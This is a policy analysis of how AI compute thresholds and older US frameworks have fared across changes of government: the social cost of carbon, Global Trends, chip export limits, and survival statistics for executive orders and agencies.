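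Pressure can change a state law even without a court ruling. In 2024, Colorado passed a law on AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, with no compute threshold. In May 2026, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the law, the state replaced it with a milder version that relies on notifying the people affected. The lawsuits were probably not the only cause, because Colorado's legislators had already postponed the law in August 2025, before Trump signed his order. But in Connecticut, Governor Ned Lamont signed a broad AI law in 2026 even though an industry group had asked him to veto it, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports.

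The same industry group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its president, Matt Schruers, argues that companies need one national standard and that conflicting rules hurt small firms most. This argument is stronger against state AI laws in general than against the threshold laws, which apply to a few very large developers and are nearly the same in California and New York.

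The debate in Congress has shifted toward preserving state laws. A draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced it as the FRONTIER Act, which would apply to developers of models above 10^26 operations. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Risk transparency and incident reporting are the main subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. On 19 November, after Democrats had won both chambers, Trahan proposed a federal "floor" instead, under which any stricter state law would survive. Obernolte had not agreed to the change as of 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

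Neither version looks likely to become law soon. The new Democratic majorities, at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, can block a bill that simply cancels state laws. If Trump vetoed a floor, Democrats would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override him, including those of about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. A stalemate would leave the state thresholds in place, probably until at least 2029.

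A compromise over preemption might be more dangerous to the state threshold laws than an outright fight. On 22 November the National Governors Association, which represents governors of both parties, asked Congress to preserve state authority over AI. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that the governors want Washington to oversee risks of national and international scope, while states regulate how people use AI in areas the states already govern. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, took a similar position on a panel in December. He opposed the three-year override because "three years is a lifetime in AI", but would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Because the threshold laws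 address catastrophic risks, Congress could give the governors what they asked for and still override SB 53. It might then write the threshold into a federal statute, or put nothing in its place.

### How a fixed figure ages

A legislature can also weaken a threshold by leaving it alone. How much it weakens depends on what the figure was for.

Suppose regulators want the threshold to keep picking out the few largest training runs. If those runs grow fourfold a year, as they were doing in 2024, the threshold has to grow at the same rate. Now suppose they want it to pick out a fixed level of ability, and that better algorithms halve the compute needed for that level every year (an assumed rate, for illustration). Then the threshold has to fall by half each year. Starting from 10^26 FLOP in October 2023, three years later the two aims require:

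Largest runs: 10^26 × 4^3 = 6.4 × 10^27 FLOP

Fixed ability: 10^26 ÷ 2^3 = 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP

The second figure is 512 times smaller than the first, and a legislature that leaves 10^26 in place achieves neither aim.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had already shown the second problem in December 2024. Its V3 model used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which by the usual estimate took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. In the company's own tests, V3 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o, then one of the leading models.

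The AI Act does not settle which aim the Commission should pursue when it updates the figure. Article 51 requires the Commission to take account of algorithmic improvements, which are a reason to lower the threshold, and of more efficient hardware, which is a reason to raise it. The figure must also "reflect the state of the art", which suggests raising it as the largest training runs grow. A Commission could cite the same sentence whether it favoured or opposed strict rules. In the meantime, the Commission can designate a capable small model, while California has no equivalent mechanism.

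California's SB 1047 would have let a state agency set a new compute threshold from 2027. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year and recommends changes, but only the legislature can make them. A governor therefore cannot quietly raise the threshold until it covers nobody, but the figure will go out of date unless legislators keep updating it. SB 53 also counts the compute developers use to refine a model after the main training run, so the threshold will cover more models as that use grows. The $500 million revenue threshold, by contrast, can miss a well-funded start-up with a very capable model and few customers.

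### Thresholds that companies write

For models trained with more than 10^26 operations, SB 53 relies on a second set of thresholds, which the companies write. A large developer's framework has to explain which abilities would make a model a catastrophic risk and what the company would do if it found them, but the state does not prescribe either. The European system is similar for companies that have signed its voluntary code of practice. They define how much systemic risk is acceptable and report to the AI Office. The open letter to EU leaders complained that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and asked for staff who could check them.

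There are good reasons to let developers set capability thresholds. They know their models better than legislators do and can revise a threshold in weeks when a new danger appears, but they can also revise it to serve their own interests.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its 2023 policy, which had been the model for many others. Earlier versions committed the company to pause if a model reached a dangerous level of ability before adequate safeguards were ready. Semafor reported at the time that, under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning is that a pause by one developer achieves little if a less careful rival carries on. That may well be true, but the change makes the consequence of crossing a threshold depend on competitors' progress. Anthropic replaced the commitment with regular published reports on its models'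 risks and a plan for improving its safeguards.

The revision came less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, and the law did not prevent it. Anthropic has a separate document for complying with SB 53, so the old promise to pause was voluntary. Even if the promise had been in the legal document, Anthropic could have dropped it by publishing the new text and its reasons within 30 days. California's attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its published framework or making false statements about it, but has no power under SB 53 to reject a weaker framework.

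## The longer record of carbon costs, intelligence forecasts and computer export limits

AI thresholds have been through very few changes of government, but some older American frameworks have been through several. Federal agencies have put an official price on carbon emissions, intelligence analysts have forecast global conditions 20 years ahead, and export officials have limited the speed of computers American firms may sell abroad. Presidents of both parties have inherited each of these frameworks, which resemble AI thresholds in some respects.

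### How agencies price a ton of carbon dioxide

The social cost of carbon is an estimate, in dollars, of the harm from emitting one more metric ton of carbon dioxide in a given year. Agencies use it to compare the benefits of a regulation, such as a fuel economy standard, with its costs. The harm continues for centuries, so the estimate includes an official forecast.

*Social Cost of Carbon* (2020), from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, explains how analysts calculate the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide. They project population, economic growth and emissions, and run a computer model of the climate and the economy on those projections. Then they add a ton of carbon dioxide and run the model again. The extra ton slightly raises the concentration of the gas and therefore the temperature, which changes harvests, flood damage, health and energy bills. The difference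 between the two runs is the damage from that ton in each future year. The government's models ran to 2300 because most of the warming from carbon dioxide lasts well over a thousand years.

The last step is discounting, which converts future damage into a value today. For damage D that occurs t years from now, at a yearly discount rate r:

Present value = D ÷ (1 + r)^t

For $100 of damage in 100 years:

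At 2%: 100 ÷ 1.02^100 = 100 ÷ 7.245 ≈ $13.80

At 3%: 100 ÷ 1.03^100 = 100 ÷ 19.22 ≈ $5.20

At 7%: 100 ÷ 1.07^100 = 100 ÷ 867.7 ≈ $0.12

An official who raises the discount rate from 2% to 7% makes damage a century from now count for about 120 times less, without disputing anything about the climate. The case for a high rate is that money spent on cutting emissions could have gone into private investment, which earns roughly 7%. The case for a low rate is that most of the people harmed are not yet alive, and that the interest savers accept for waiting is a better guide to how society values the future.

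Officials also have to decide whether to count climate damage outside the United States. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025), supporters of a worldwide figure argue that harm abroad also affects Americans, and that American emissions cuts may persuade other countries to make their own. Opponents doubt that other countries will do so, and want agencies to judge American rules by their effects at home.

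### Official values from Obama to Biden

Agencies began using the estimate regularly after a federal appeals court sent back a fuel economy rule in 2008 because the Transportation Department had put no value on cutting emissions. The judges accepted a range of possible values, but held that the right one was "certainly not zero". Agencies then chose their own figures, which according to GAO ran from $0 to $159 a ton. In 2009 Barack Obama's White House convened a working group to agree on one set of figures.

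The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon's *Technical Support Document* (2010) averaged the results of three academic models, weighting them equally. It put the cost of a ton emitted in 2010 at $5 with a 5% discount rate, $21 at 3% and $35 at 2.5%, in 2007 dollars. It added a fourth value of $65 for the chance of unexpectedly severe damage. The group treated $21 as the central value and called all four values provisional.

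Three years later the group switched to newer versions of the same models and kept the same discount rates. By 2016 the official central value for a ton emitted in 2020 had risen from about $32 to $51, in 2020 dollars. That was an increase of nearly 60% under one president, mostly because academics had revised their models.

In March 2017 Trump disbanded the group and withdrew its estimates. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), whose economists had run the group's three models, ran them again for Trump, counting only damage within the United States and using discount rates of 3% and 7%. GAO compared the old and new values for a ton emitted in 2020, both at 3%, and found a fall from $50 to $7 (in 2018 dollars), so the narrower geography alone made the figure about seven times smaller. The 7% rate lowered the bottom of the new range to $1, according to Resources, the magazine of the think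 tank Resources for the Future, which gave the range as $1 to $7.

Biden re-established the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases on his first day in office. Within weeks, the group's *Technical Support Document* (2021) restored the 2016 values, adjusted only for inflation. The group promised a full update by January 2022 but was still working on it in November 2023, when EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) appeared with new models and lower discount rates. The report put the cost of a ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 at $120 with a 2.5% discount rate, $190 with 2% and $340 with 1.5%.

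The published tables allow a rough breakdown of the rise from $51 to $190:

$51 → $76: a discount rate of 2.5% instead of 3%, with the old models

$76 → $120: the new models, still at 2.5%

$120 → $190: a discount rate of 2% instead of 2.5%

Lower discount rates multiplied the value by about 2.4, and newer models multiplied it by about 1.6. The effect of discounting is probably a little larger than this, because EPA's new rates fall over time, which gives more weight to damage far in the future.

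| Estimate | Damage counted | Discount rate | Cost of a ton emitted in 2020, in 2020 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2010 | Worldwide | 3% | $32 |
| Obama, 2016 | Worldwide | 3% | $51 |
| Trump, first term | United States only | 3% or 7% | About $7 or $1 |
| Biden, 2021 | Worldwide | 3% | $51 |
| Biden's EPA, 2023 | Worldwide | 2% | $190 |
| Trump, from May 2025 | None | None | No official figure |

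Suppose a rule would cost $300 million and prevent 10 million tons of emissions in 2020, with no other benefits. Its benefit would be $510 million at Obama's last value, $70 million at the higher of Trump's two values, and $1.9 billion at EPA's later value. The same reduction in emissions would therefore justify the rule's cost under Obama's value and EPA's later one, but not under Trump's.

Trump's first-term officials may have kept a small figure partly because of the 2008 ruling. The court had required a value above zero but hadn't set one, so even $1 could comply.

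### From a low figure to none

*Executive Order 14154—Unleashing American Energy* (Trump, 2025), signed on the first day of Trump's second term, disbanded the group again, withdrew its estimates and told EPA to consider eliminating the calculation. The order criticised the estimate for "politicization" and for lacking a foundation in legislation. The second criticism was reasonable, since Congress had never set the number or the method by law. EPA then announced that it was revisiting the figure, which its administrator, Lee Zeldin, blamed for imposing "major costs".

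In May 2025 Jeffrey Bossert Clark, the White House's acting regulatory chief, told agencies that the occasions for putting a dollar value on emissions would be "few to none" (*Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"*, 2025). The government would no longer maintain a common estimate. *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* (Chemnick, 2025) reported this as the end of the $190 figure.

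Clark argued that the estimate was too uncertain to use. He wrote that nobody could predict world population, growth or technology that far ahead and that economists disagreed about discount rates. He even listed as uncertain whether human emissions were changing the climate. He concluded that weighing such a figure against concrete costs would mislead the public. In January, the Heritage Foundation (2025), a conservative think tank, had made the narrower and stronger argument that the models' damage functions, the formulas that turn warming into lost income, were arbitrary.

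The damage functions were a weakness. Obama's working group had called its models "imperfect and incomplete", and in 2023 EPA replaced the damage functions with three new ones. But EPA thought its estimates were probably still too low, because they left out most of the damage from extreme weather and changes in rainfall. Uncertainty about the size of a harm is a reason to give a wide range. Leaving the harm out of the sum has the same effect as valuing it at zero. Michael Greenstone, an economist who helped create the official estimate, told Friedman of the New York Times that a policy could assume climate change would have no impacts, "but that does not make it so".

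Clark also said he knew of no Supreme Court decision requiring agencies to put a dollar value on emissions. If an appeals court had ruled otherwise, he said, agencies should consult the Justice Department about "nonacquiescence", which means declining to follow a court's reasoning outside the case it decided. The 2008 ruling had helped to keep some estimate in use for 17 years, though it had never protected a particular one. Officials were now looking for ways to avoid following it.

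Eliminating the carbon cost figure may not last any longer than lowering it did. Biden restored the old values about a month after taking office in 2021, and a later president could still use EPA's 2023 estimates, which outside experts reviewed. The federal values Trump had withdrawn also remained in use in some states. GAO found in 2020 that California, Minnesota and New York had based their own estimates largely on them. Similarly, California and New York put the 10^26 threshold for AI models into law after Trump revoked the order that introduced it.

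The social cost of carbon is a good comparison for the forecast built into an AI threshold. A new administration could keep the testers and their benchmarks but change an assumption about whose losses matter, much as Trump's first administration kept EPA's models but changed what they counted. The comparison is weaker for the effects of such a change. Revising the social cost of carbon shifts the estimated costs and benefits of hundreds of rules incrementally, whereas a threshold puts each model on one side or the other. Developers can also design a model to fall just below a threshold, which has no equivalent for a ton of carbon dioxide.

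### The end of Global Trends

The National Intelligence Council coordinates analysis across the American intelligence agencies. From 1997 to 2021 it published seven *Global Trends* reports, each looking 15 to 20 years ahead for future policymakers. The series survived four changes of president, all of which changed the party in power. The last edition, *Global Trends 2040*, is dated March 2021, so its writers must have done most of the work during Trump's first term.

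The next edition was due in 2025. That August, Tulsi Gabbard, Trump's Director of National Intelligence, abolished the council's Strategic Futures Group, which wrote the reports, and rejected the draft. Paul Pillar, a former intelligence officer, criticised the decision in the QOSHE column *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future* and noted that earlier editions had identified global pandemics as a possibility.

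Gabbard's office, known as ODNI, said in its *Fact Sheet* that her team had found the draft violated professional standards of analysis to promote a political agenda "counter to all of the current President's national security priorities". Poor analysis is a good reason to reject a draft, but a forecast can contradict a president's priorities and still be right. Outsiders can't check the complaint about standards because the draft is not public. Former officials told the New York Times, as cited in Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*, that the draft's material on climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels. They may have known the draft well, but they also had reason to defend it.

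The council itself survived. It moved to ODNI's main campus, and Gabbard gave it work from other centres she was cutting. It also helped write ODNI's *2026 ATA* (2026), the annual threat assessment that intelligence chiefs present to Congress. The law has required that assessment since the end of 2020, whereas *Global Trends* seems to have been published by custom.

The law is only part of the explanation. The annual report is also more useful to a sitting president because it covers threats he may have to deal with that year. Gabbard generally preferred near-term work. According to the same fact sheet, the intelligence agencies' research arm was to stop investing in "long-term concepts that may or may not be relevant". The council survived with less room to look ahead, as did the AI testing centre after Lutnick narrowed its work to "demonstrable risks".

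Survival also did not guarantee independence, because a statute can make officials publish a report every year but can't easily control what they put in it. ODNI later listed removing "politicized leadership" at the council among its achievements.

*Global Trends* resembles an AI threshold only slightly. It set no limits and imposed no duties, so no company gained or lost when it ended. It is more like the work of a testing centre, whose findings can also embarrass a government. But a testing centre can show officials a model breaking into a computer today, which is harder to dismiss as political than a scenario for 2045.

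### Why Congress closed one office and kept another

In 1995 Congress closed one of its expert offices, the Office of Technology Assessment, and kept another, the Congressional Budget Office. Each cost a little over $20 million a year. Republicans had just won both chambers. Bill Clinton, a Democrat, remained president, so this was not a change of administration, but the new congressional leaders also had to decide which of their predecessors' institutions to keep.

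Congress had created the technology office in 1972 to study the likely effects of new technologies. A board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, oversaw it. The new majority had promised to cut Congress's own spending, and its members complained that the office's studies arrived too late and duplicated work available elsewhere. Some conservatives also remembered its sceptical reports on Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme. The House at one stage backed a proposal by Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, to keep the office's work going. But the final budget provided money only to shut the office down, and it closed at the end of September.

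Congress did not repeal the 1972 law, so it still establishes an office that has had no staff for more than 30 years.

Unlike the technology office, the budget office had a routine role in legislation. A 1974 law requires it to estimate the cost of nearly every bill that a committee approves. If members had closed it, they would have needed another source of figures almost immediately, and the obvious alternative was the White House, which the other party held. Republicans also needed credible estimates for their plan to balance the budget. During the government shutdown that November, they insisted that any balanced budget agreement with Clinton use the budget office's figures.

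There were political differences too. In 1994 the budget office had concluded that most of the spending under Clinton's health plan belonged in the federal budget, which helped the plan's opponents. The new majority could also choose the budget office's next director, June O'Neill, who took over in 1995. A comparison of only two offices can't show how much each difference mattered. The budget office's role in procedure seems the most important, because it has lasted through many changes of majority, including under leaders who disliked its estimates.

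Neither the technology office nor the budget office set thresholds, so they are comparable only to bodies that measure AI capabilities. The American testing centre is more like the technology office, because the NSA could keep identifying covered frontier models without it. The EU's AI Office is more like the budget office, because the AI Act gives it work that someone would have to do as long as the law stands.

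Since 2002 GAO has done some of the technology office's former work, carrying out technology assessments for Congress alongside the audits that members of both parties already wanted from it.

### Computer limits under Clinton and Bush

Export controls on computers are the older framework most like a compute threshold. Officials set a computing speed, and companies need a licence to sell faster machines to certain countries.

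In the 1990s, US export rules measured computer speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The Clinton administration's January 1996 rules let firms sell computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence to civilian buyers in about 50 countries, including China, Russia and India. For military buyers in those countries, the limit was 2,000. Many Republicans thought this was too generous to China. In 1997 Congress passed a law requiring firms to notify the government before selling these countries a computer above 2,000 MTOPS. The law let the president raise that figure, but he had to give Congress his reasons and wait 180 days.

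Ordinary computers kept catching up with the limits. In 1999 they restricted foreign sales of Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop machine. Clinton raised the limits repeatedly, reaching 85,000 MTOPS in January 2001, days before he left office. A year later George W. Bush raised the figure again:

7,000 (January 1996) → 85,000 (January 2001) → 190,000 (January 2002)

190,000 ÷ 7,000 ≈ 27

A 27-fold rise in six years means the limit doubled about every 15 months. Bush's party had attacked Clinton over computer sales to China, but Bush kept Clinton's framework and continued to raise the limit as Clinton had. The licensing requirement, the officials who ran it and the method of measurement all stayed. The system was designed to be updated, so the threshold still counts as having survived at a higher figure. Because computers were getting faster, leaving the limit at 85,000 would in effect have tightened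 the rule.

GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, criticised the whole approach in 2000. It argued that controls on single machines did little when buyers could link many slower ones into a cluster. In 2006 Bush's officials replaced MTOPS with a measure based on floating-point operations, but the new measure still rated individual systems. Biden's officials faced a similar problem in their draft reporting rule of 2024.

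The legal history of these controls also shows that executive orders can outlast the president who issued them. The main export control statute expired in August 2001. Bush kept the rules in force with an order under emergency powers, and Barack Obama and then Trump renewed the emergency declaration every year until Congress passed a new law in 2018. For 17 years, through two changes of party, the system depended on a declaration that any of the three presidents could have ended. They renewed it because they all wanted the power to control exports.

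### The chip limits of 2022

On 7 October 2022 BIS, the Commerce Department's export control office, set a limit for chips used to train AI models. Officials multiplied a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it was working on. If the result was 4,800 or more, and the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, an exporter needed a licence to sell it to China, and BIS would usually refuse to grant one.

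Nvidia's A100, then in wide use for training language models, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

312 × 16 = 4,992

The A100's score of 4,992 is 4% above the limit. The score multiplies speed by the number of bits so that a seller can't change it by quoting a different precision. The A100 handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, so its score is the same for both (624 × 8 or 312 × 16).

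Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. It was legal to sell because it failed the second condition. In October 2023 BIS removed that condition and added limits on how much performance a company could pack into each square millimetre of chip, with lower figures starting at 1,600 and 2,400. Nvidia then designed the H20:

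148 × 16 = 2,368

The H20 scored just under 2,400, and its density was low enough to avoid the other limits. The rule covered calculation but not memory speed, and Nvidia gave the chip very fast memory, which matters more for running a finished model than for training one. AI developers could respond to a training-compute threshold in much the same way, for example by using more compute when a model answers questions.

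### What Trump's second administration did with the limits

In its last week, the Biden administration added another export rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, published on 15 January 2025. It divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips freely, most other countries faced caps, and China, Russia and others under arms embargoes remained largely barred. The rule also restricted the export of unpublished weights from models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, so the effective threshold would have risen as open models improved.

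On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. It objected to the burden on American firms and to the treatment of dozens of friendly countries as second-tier. A published regulation therefore lost its effect through an announcement. An exemption in American law made this easier, because most export rules don't need the usual public notice and comment.

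The 4,800 limit remained in force, but Trump's officials did not let it decide what Nvidia could sell. In April 2025 they told the company that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, although that chip was below the limits. In July they reversed course, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. In December Trump said he would allow sales of a much stronger chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the government. By the 2022 formula:

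989 × 16 = 15,824

The H200 scores more than three times the limit and nearly seven times as much as the H20. In January 2026 BIS wrote the new policy into its rules. It would review applications to sell China chips scoring below 21,000 case by case, rather than presuming refusal. To qualify, the chips' memory had to be below a certain speed and the seller had to meet other conditions, such as independent testing in the United States.

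| Limit or chip | Position when Biden left office | Second Trump administration, to January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips scoring 4,800 or more | Licence needed for China, usually refused | Kept the figure, relaxed the consequence |
| H20, scoring 2,368 | No licence needed | Restricted in April 2025, allowed again that summer |
| H200, scoring 15,824 | Covered by the limit and in effect barred | Sales possible case by case |
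| Caps on chips for most countries | Due to apply from May 2025 | Dropped before they applied |
| Model weights above 10^26 operations | Due to apply from May 2025 | Dropped before they applied |

For more than a year, the meaning of the number in the chip rule changed several times, although the number itself stayed the same. The number alone therefore couldn't show whether Biden's policy had survived intact. The licence requirement did survive, and it was useful to Trump because he could sell permission to export chips only if exporting them required permission.

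The chip limits are calculated much like a compute threshold, but they have different supporters and opponents. They aim to slow a foreign rival, which members of both parties favour, and foreign buyers bear most of the burden. Nvidia opposed them and won concessions, but other American technology companies had less to lose. An AI threshold puts duties on American developers, so the long life of computer export limits probably makes thresholds look more durable than they are.

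The restriction on model weights is a much closer match. It applied to AI models, used the same 10^26 figure as Biden's reporting duty and burdened the same few developers. It lasted four months and never took effect. Its legal basis was stronger than that of Biden's AI order because Congress had authorised export controls in a 2018 statute. That authority outlasted the threshold, and the Commerce Department could use it against Mythos and Fable in 2026 without a general threshold.

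## Statistical studies of how long orders, agencies and programmes last

The carbon price, *Global Trends* and the chip limits show how a new government can end a framework, but not how often governments do so. Because people tend to remember the dramatic cases, political scientists have compiled long lists of executive orders, agencies and spending programmes and counted how many lasted. AI rules are too few and too new for such a count, but the older lists provide base rates, the share of similar things that ended in similar circumstances. These are a sensible starting point before looking at the details of a case.

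### Presidents leave most orders alone

In *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, Thrower (2017) studied the executive orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. She used survival analysis, which estimates a hazard rate, the chance that something ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. The method can include orders that were still in force when the data ended, which a researcher would otherwise have to leave out or treat as permanent.

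Thrower's theory is that how long an executive order lasts depends on the politics when a president signs it and afterwards. A president has more reason to revoke an opponent's order than an ally's. An order should also be more vulnerable if the party of the president who signed it controlled Congress at the time, because that president had less need to compromise. Thrower later wrote, in *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, that orders made during conflict between the branches of government last longer because they are of higher quality and have more consensus behind them.

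In *Executive Action that Lasts*, Lowande and Poznansky corrected Thrower's data and extended them to nearly 6,500 orders issued between 1937 and January 2021. They set aside ceremonial orders, such as those that create medals or close offices for a holiday. Presidents never revoked 74% of the remaining orders.

An average order had an 11% chance of being revoked during the next full presidential term. The chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party, and about 3 points higher if the order dated from a period of unified government, when one party held both the presidency and Congress. These differences are large relative to 11%, but most orders are not revoked even after a change of party. Many of them have already served their purpose or draw no objections, so their survival doesn't show that later presidents approve of them.

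### Trouble with the survival models

Lowande and Poznansky checked Thrower's data against the official tables and found 20 missing revocations and 65 attributed to the wrong president. Correcting these errors made little difference to her main results, but adding or removing control variables could make the estimates for the main political variables positive, negative or indistinguishable from zero. The estimates for disagreement between the old and new presidents were the most robust.

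Part of the trouble may be that revocations are not independent events. In 1986 Ronald Reagan signed a single order that revoked more than 360 others, about 23% of all the revocations in Thrower's data. His White House described them as obsolete or inactive, so counting them as separate decisions gives one piece of housekeeping enormous weight. Orders also form chains, in which one amends another, so revoking the first means revoking the rest.

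Lowande and Poznansky therefore simply checked whether a president revoked each order in the next full term. This reduces the influence of housekeeping, which often happens decades later. It also limits their estimates of political effects to the first few years of an order's life.

### Orders whose results are hard to undo

A president can revoke an order without reversing what it has already done. Lowande and Poznansky classified an order's results as hard to undo if the order did at least one of three things:

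- released something the government could not recover, for example by selling land or publishing secrets
- moved or physically altered property, for example by building a base
- assigned property or people to a particular purpose, for example by deploying troops or setting aside land for wildlife

About 41% of orders met this definition. Orders that set up task forces, delegated powers or asked for recommendations did not, even if they later led to something permanent.

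The researchers classified 63% of the orders by using a computer to search their titles for phrases such as "setting aside" and "task force". They read the rest without knowing the date or the president. Two readers working separately agreed on 88.5% of 200 trial orders. The researchers classified each order by what it did, not by how difficult it later proved to reverse, so the category does not assume the result they were looking for. They had to assume that officials carried out the orders.

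Presidents eventually revoked 30% of the reversible orders and 21% of those whose results were hard to undo. In the next full term, the chance of revocation was 6.6 percentage points lower for the hard-to-undo orders. The effects of party and unified government came mostly from the reversible orders, although for party the difference between the two groups was too uncertain to rely on.

For example, Barack Obama's 2015 order on surplus military equipment recalled tracked armoured vehicles, grenade launchers and bayonets from local police. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but this had no practical effect on what the police received. By then the military had scrapped much of the equipment, and in Michigan the National Guard had blown up the vehicles for target practice. Police forces that wanted replacements would have had to pay for shipping again, knowing that the next president might recall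 the new equipment too.

Biden's AI order, Executive Order 14110, would almost certainly count as reversible. It mostly told agencies to write guidance and collect reports, and a reporting duty works only as long as officials keep asking. Only about 10 of the 104 technology orders had results that were hard to undo. Biden's order did have some permanent effects. Officials keep what they learned from companies in the 2024 survey, and NIST cannot recall guidance that people have downloaded. But these effects do little to protect the policy, because information about 2024 models loses value as companies replace them.

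A policy can also gain protection by strengthening groups that later defend it, which political scientists call policy feedback. Reagan's 1982 order on government secrets slowed the release of old documents from about 33 million pages a year to about 10 million, but it could not make published documents secret again. Regular reports from an oversight office made permanent under Jimmy Carter also helped historians and journalists notice what Reagan was doing. The American AI testing centre could have built a similar audience for its assessments, but in June 2026 officials told it to stop publishing them.

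### How many American agencies close

Political scientists once thought that government agencies almost never closed. Herbert Kaufman found in a 1976 book that only 27 of 421 had done so. But he compared the agencies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973, so he missed every agency that opened and closed in between.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, avoided this problem by listing 426 federal agencies that opened between 1946 and 1997. He took them from the government's official manual and left out advisory bodies. He wrote that 251 of them, "or 62%", had closed by the end of 1997. The percentage is wrong:

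251 ÷ 426 = 58.9%

Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, counted 250 closures among 423 agencies, or 59%. That is a better figure to quote than 62%, which seems to come from his statement that 38% of the agencies were still open when the data ended. That statement does not match his count, which leaves 41% open.

The 59% covers a period of up to 52 years, so it greatly overstates the danger of any single change of president. Lewis's main model in 2002 used 6,477 agency-years, each being one agency in one calendar year. A crude average that ignores age and politics is therefore:

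251 ÷ 6,477 ≈ 3.9% a year

0.961^4 ≈ 85% still open after four years

Lewis then estimated how different conditions change this risk. In his model, a coefficient b multiplies the yearly risk by e^b, other things being equal:

President from a different party than at the agency's creation: e^0.52 ≈ 1.68

Unified government: e^0.67 ≈ 1.95

Agency created by statute: e^(−0.73) ≈ 0.48

A hostile president therefore raises the risk by about two thirds, unified government roughly doubles it, and a statute roughly halves it. The risk is greatest when full control of government passes from one party to the other. The size of that increase is unclear, because Lewis put it at 236% but the coefficients in his table imply nearly 390%.

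After Dwight Eisenhower took office in 1953, his agriculture secretary closed the Bureau of Agricultural Economics, which made forecasts, and gave its work to two other services. Some members of Congress had disliked its predictions of cotton prices. But the bureau had other opponents, including the conservative Farm Bureau Federation and Southerners who objected to its treatment of race in a survey in Mississippi, so the forecasts may not have been the deciding reason.

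### Age, legal origin and insulation from the president

An older theory held that new agencies are the most vulnerable because they have not yet built up support. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, tested it on the same list, excluding temporary agencies. Of the 398 agencies left, 227 (57%) had closed. The risk of closure started low, rose for some years and then fell. Carpenter and Lewis give the peak as five years in their abstract and 12 in their conclusion, and their models allow for anything from two years to about 12.

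Their explanation is that closing an agency is expensive and hard to reverse, so politicians wait until they have seen it fail or defy them. This is supported by the finding that agencies were safer when the government had a large deficit, even though politicians usually justify closures as a way to save money. The American testing centre opened in November 2023, so it was 14 months old at its first change of president. If the pattern applies to it, its years of greatest risk may still be to come.

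Carpenter and Lewis also compared agencies by legal origin. Agencies set up by executive order were the least durable. Compared with those, agencies set up by departmental order, as the testing centre was, faced about a third less risk of being abolished, though this estimate is uncertain. Agencies with a statute faced about two thirds less risk. Jay Obernolte's bill to write the centre into law would therefore move it into a much safer group.

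In his 2004 article, Lewis looked at other ways in which Congress shields agencies from presidents. He estimated the chance that an agency would last 50 years:

| Feature | With it | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt from normal White House budget review | About 60% | About 20% |
| Regulates industry | About 48% | About 25% |
| Leaders serve fixed terms | About 35% | About 25% |

Requiring both parties to have seats on an agency's governing body more than doubled its chance of lasting 50 years. Lewis argues that shielded agencies follow policies closer to those of the typical member of Congress, who then has little reason to close them. He could not measure agencies' policies, so he assumed this part of the argument.

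The testing centre has none of these protections, and the White House removed one of its directors after four days.

These comparisons probably overstate how much a statute or a fixed term helps an agency survive. Congress is more likely to give legal protection to an agency that already has strong support, which would help it survive anyway. Lewis accounted for an agency's function and whether one party controlled the government when it opened, but he could not measure support directly. A statute passed over strong objections might protect the centre less than his averages suggest.

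### British agencies and American programmes

Greasley and Hanretty, in *Credibility and agency termination under parliamentarism*, studied 723 British public bodies between 1985 and 2008 and found that a change of party in government did not affect their risk of closure. The bodies all worked at some distance from ministers, and included regulators, advisory committees and consumer councils. If the American pattern held, a change of party should raise the risk even more in Britain, because a British government usually controls Parliament and can close an agency more easily than an American president can.

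Regulators lasted longer than other bodies. Greasley and Hanretty had expected this, because a government that abolishes a regulator makes investors doubt its other promises. Bodies were more likely to close under right-wing governments and under governments with heavy debts, and debt made more difference when the left was in power.

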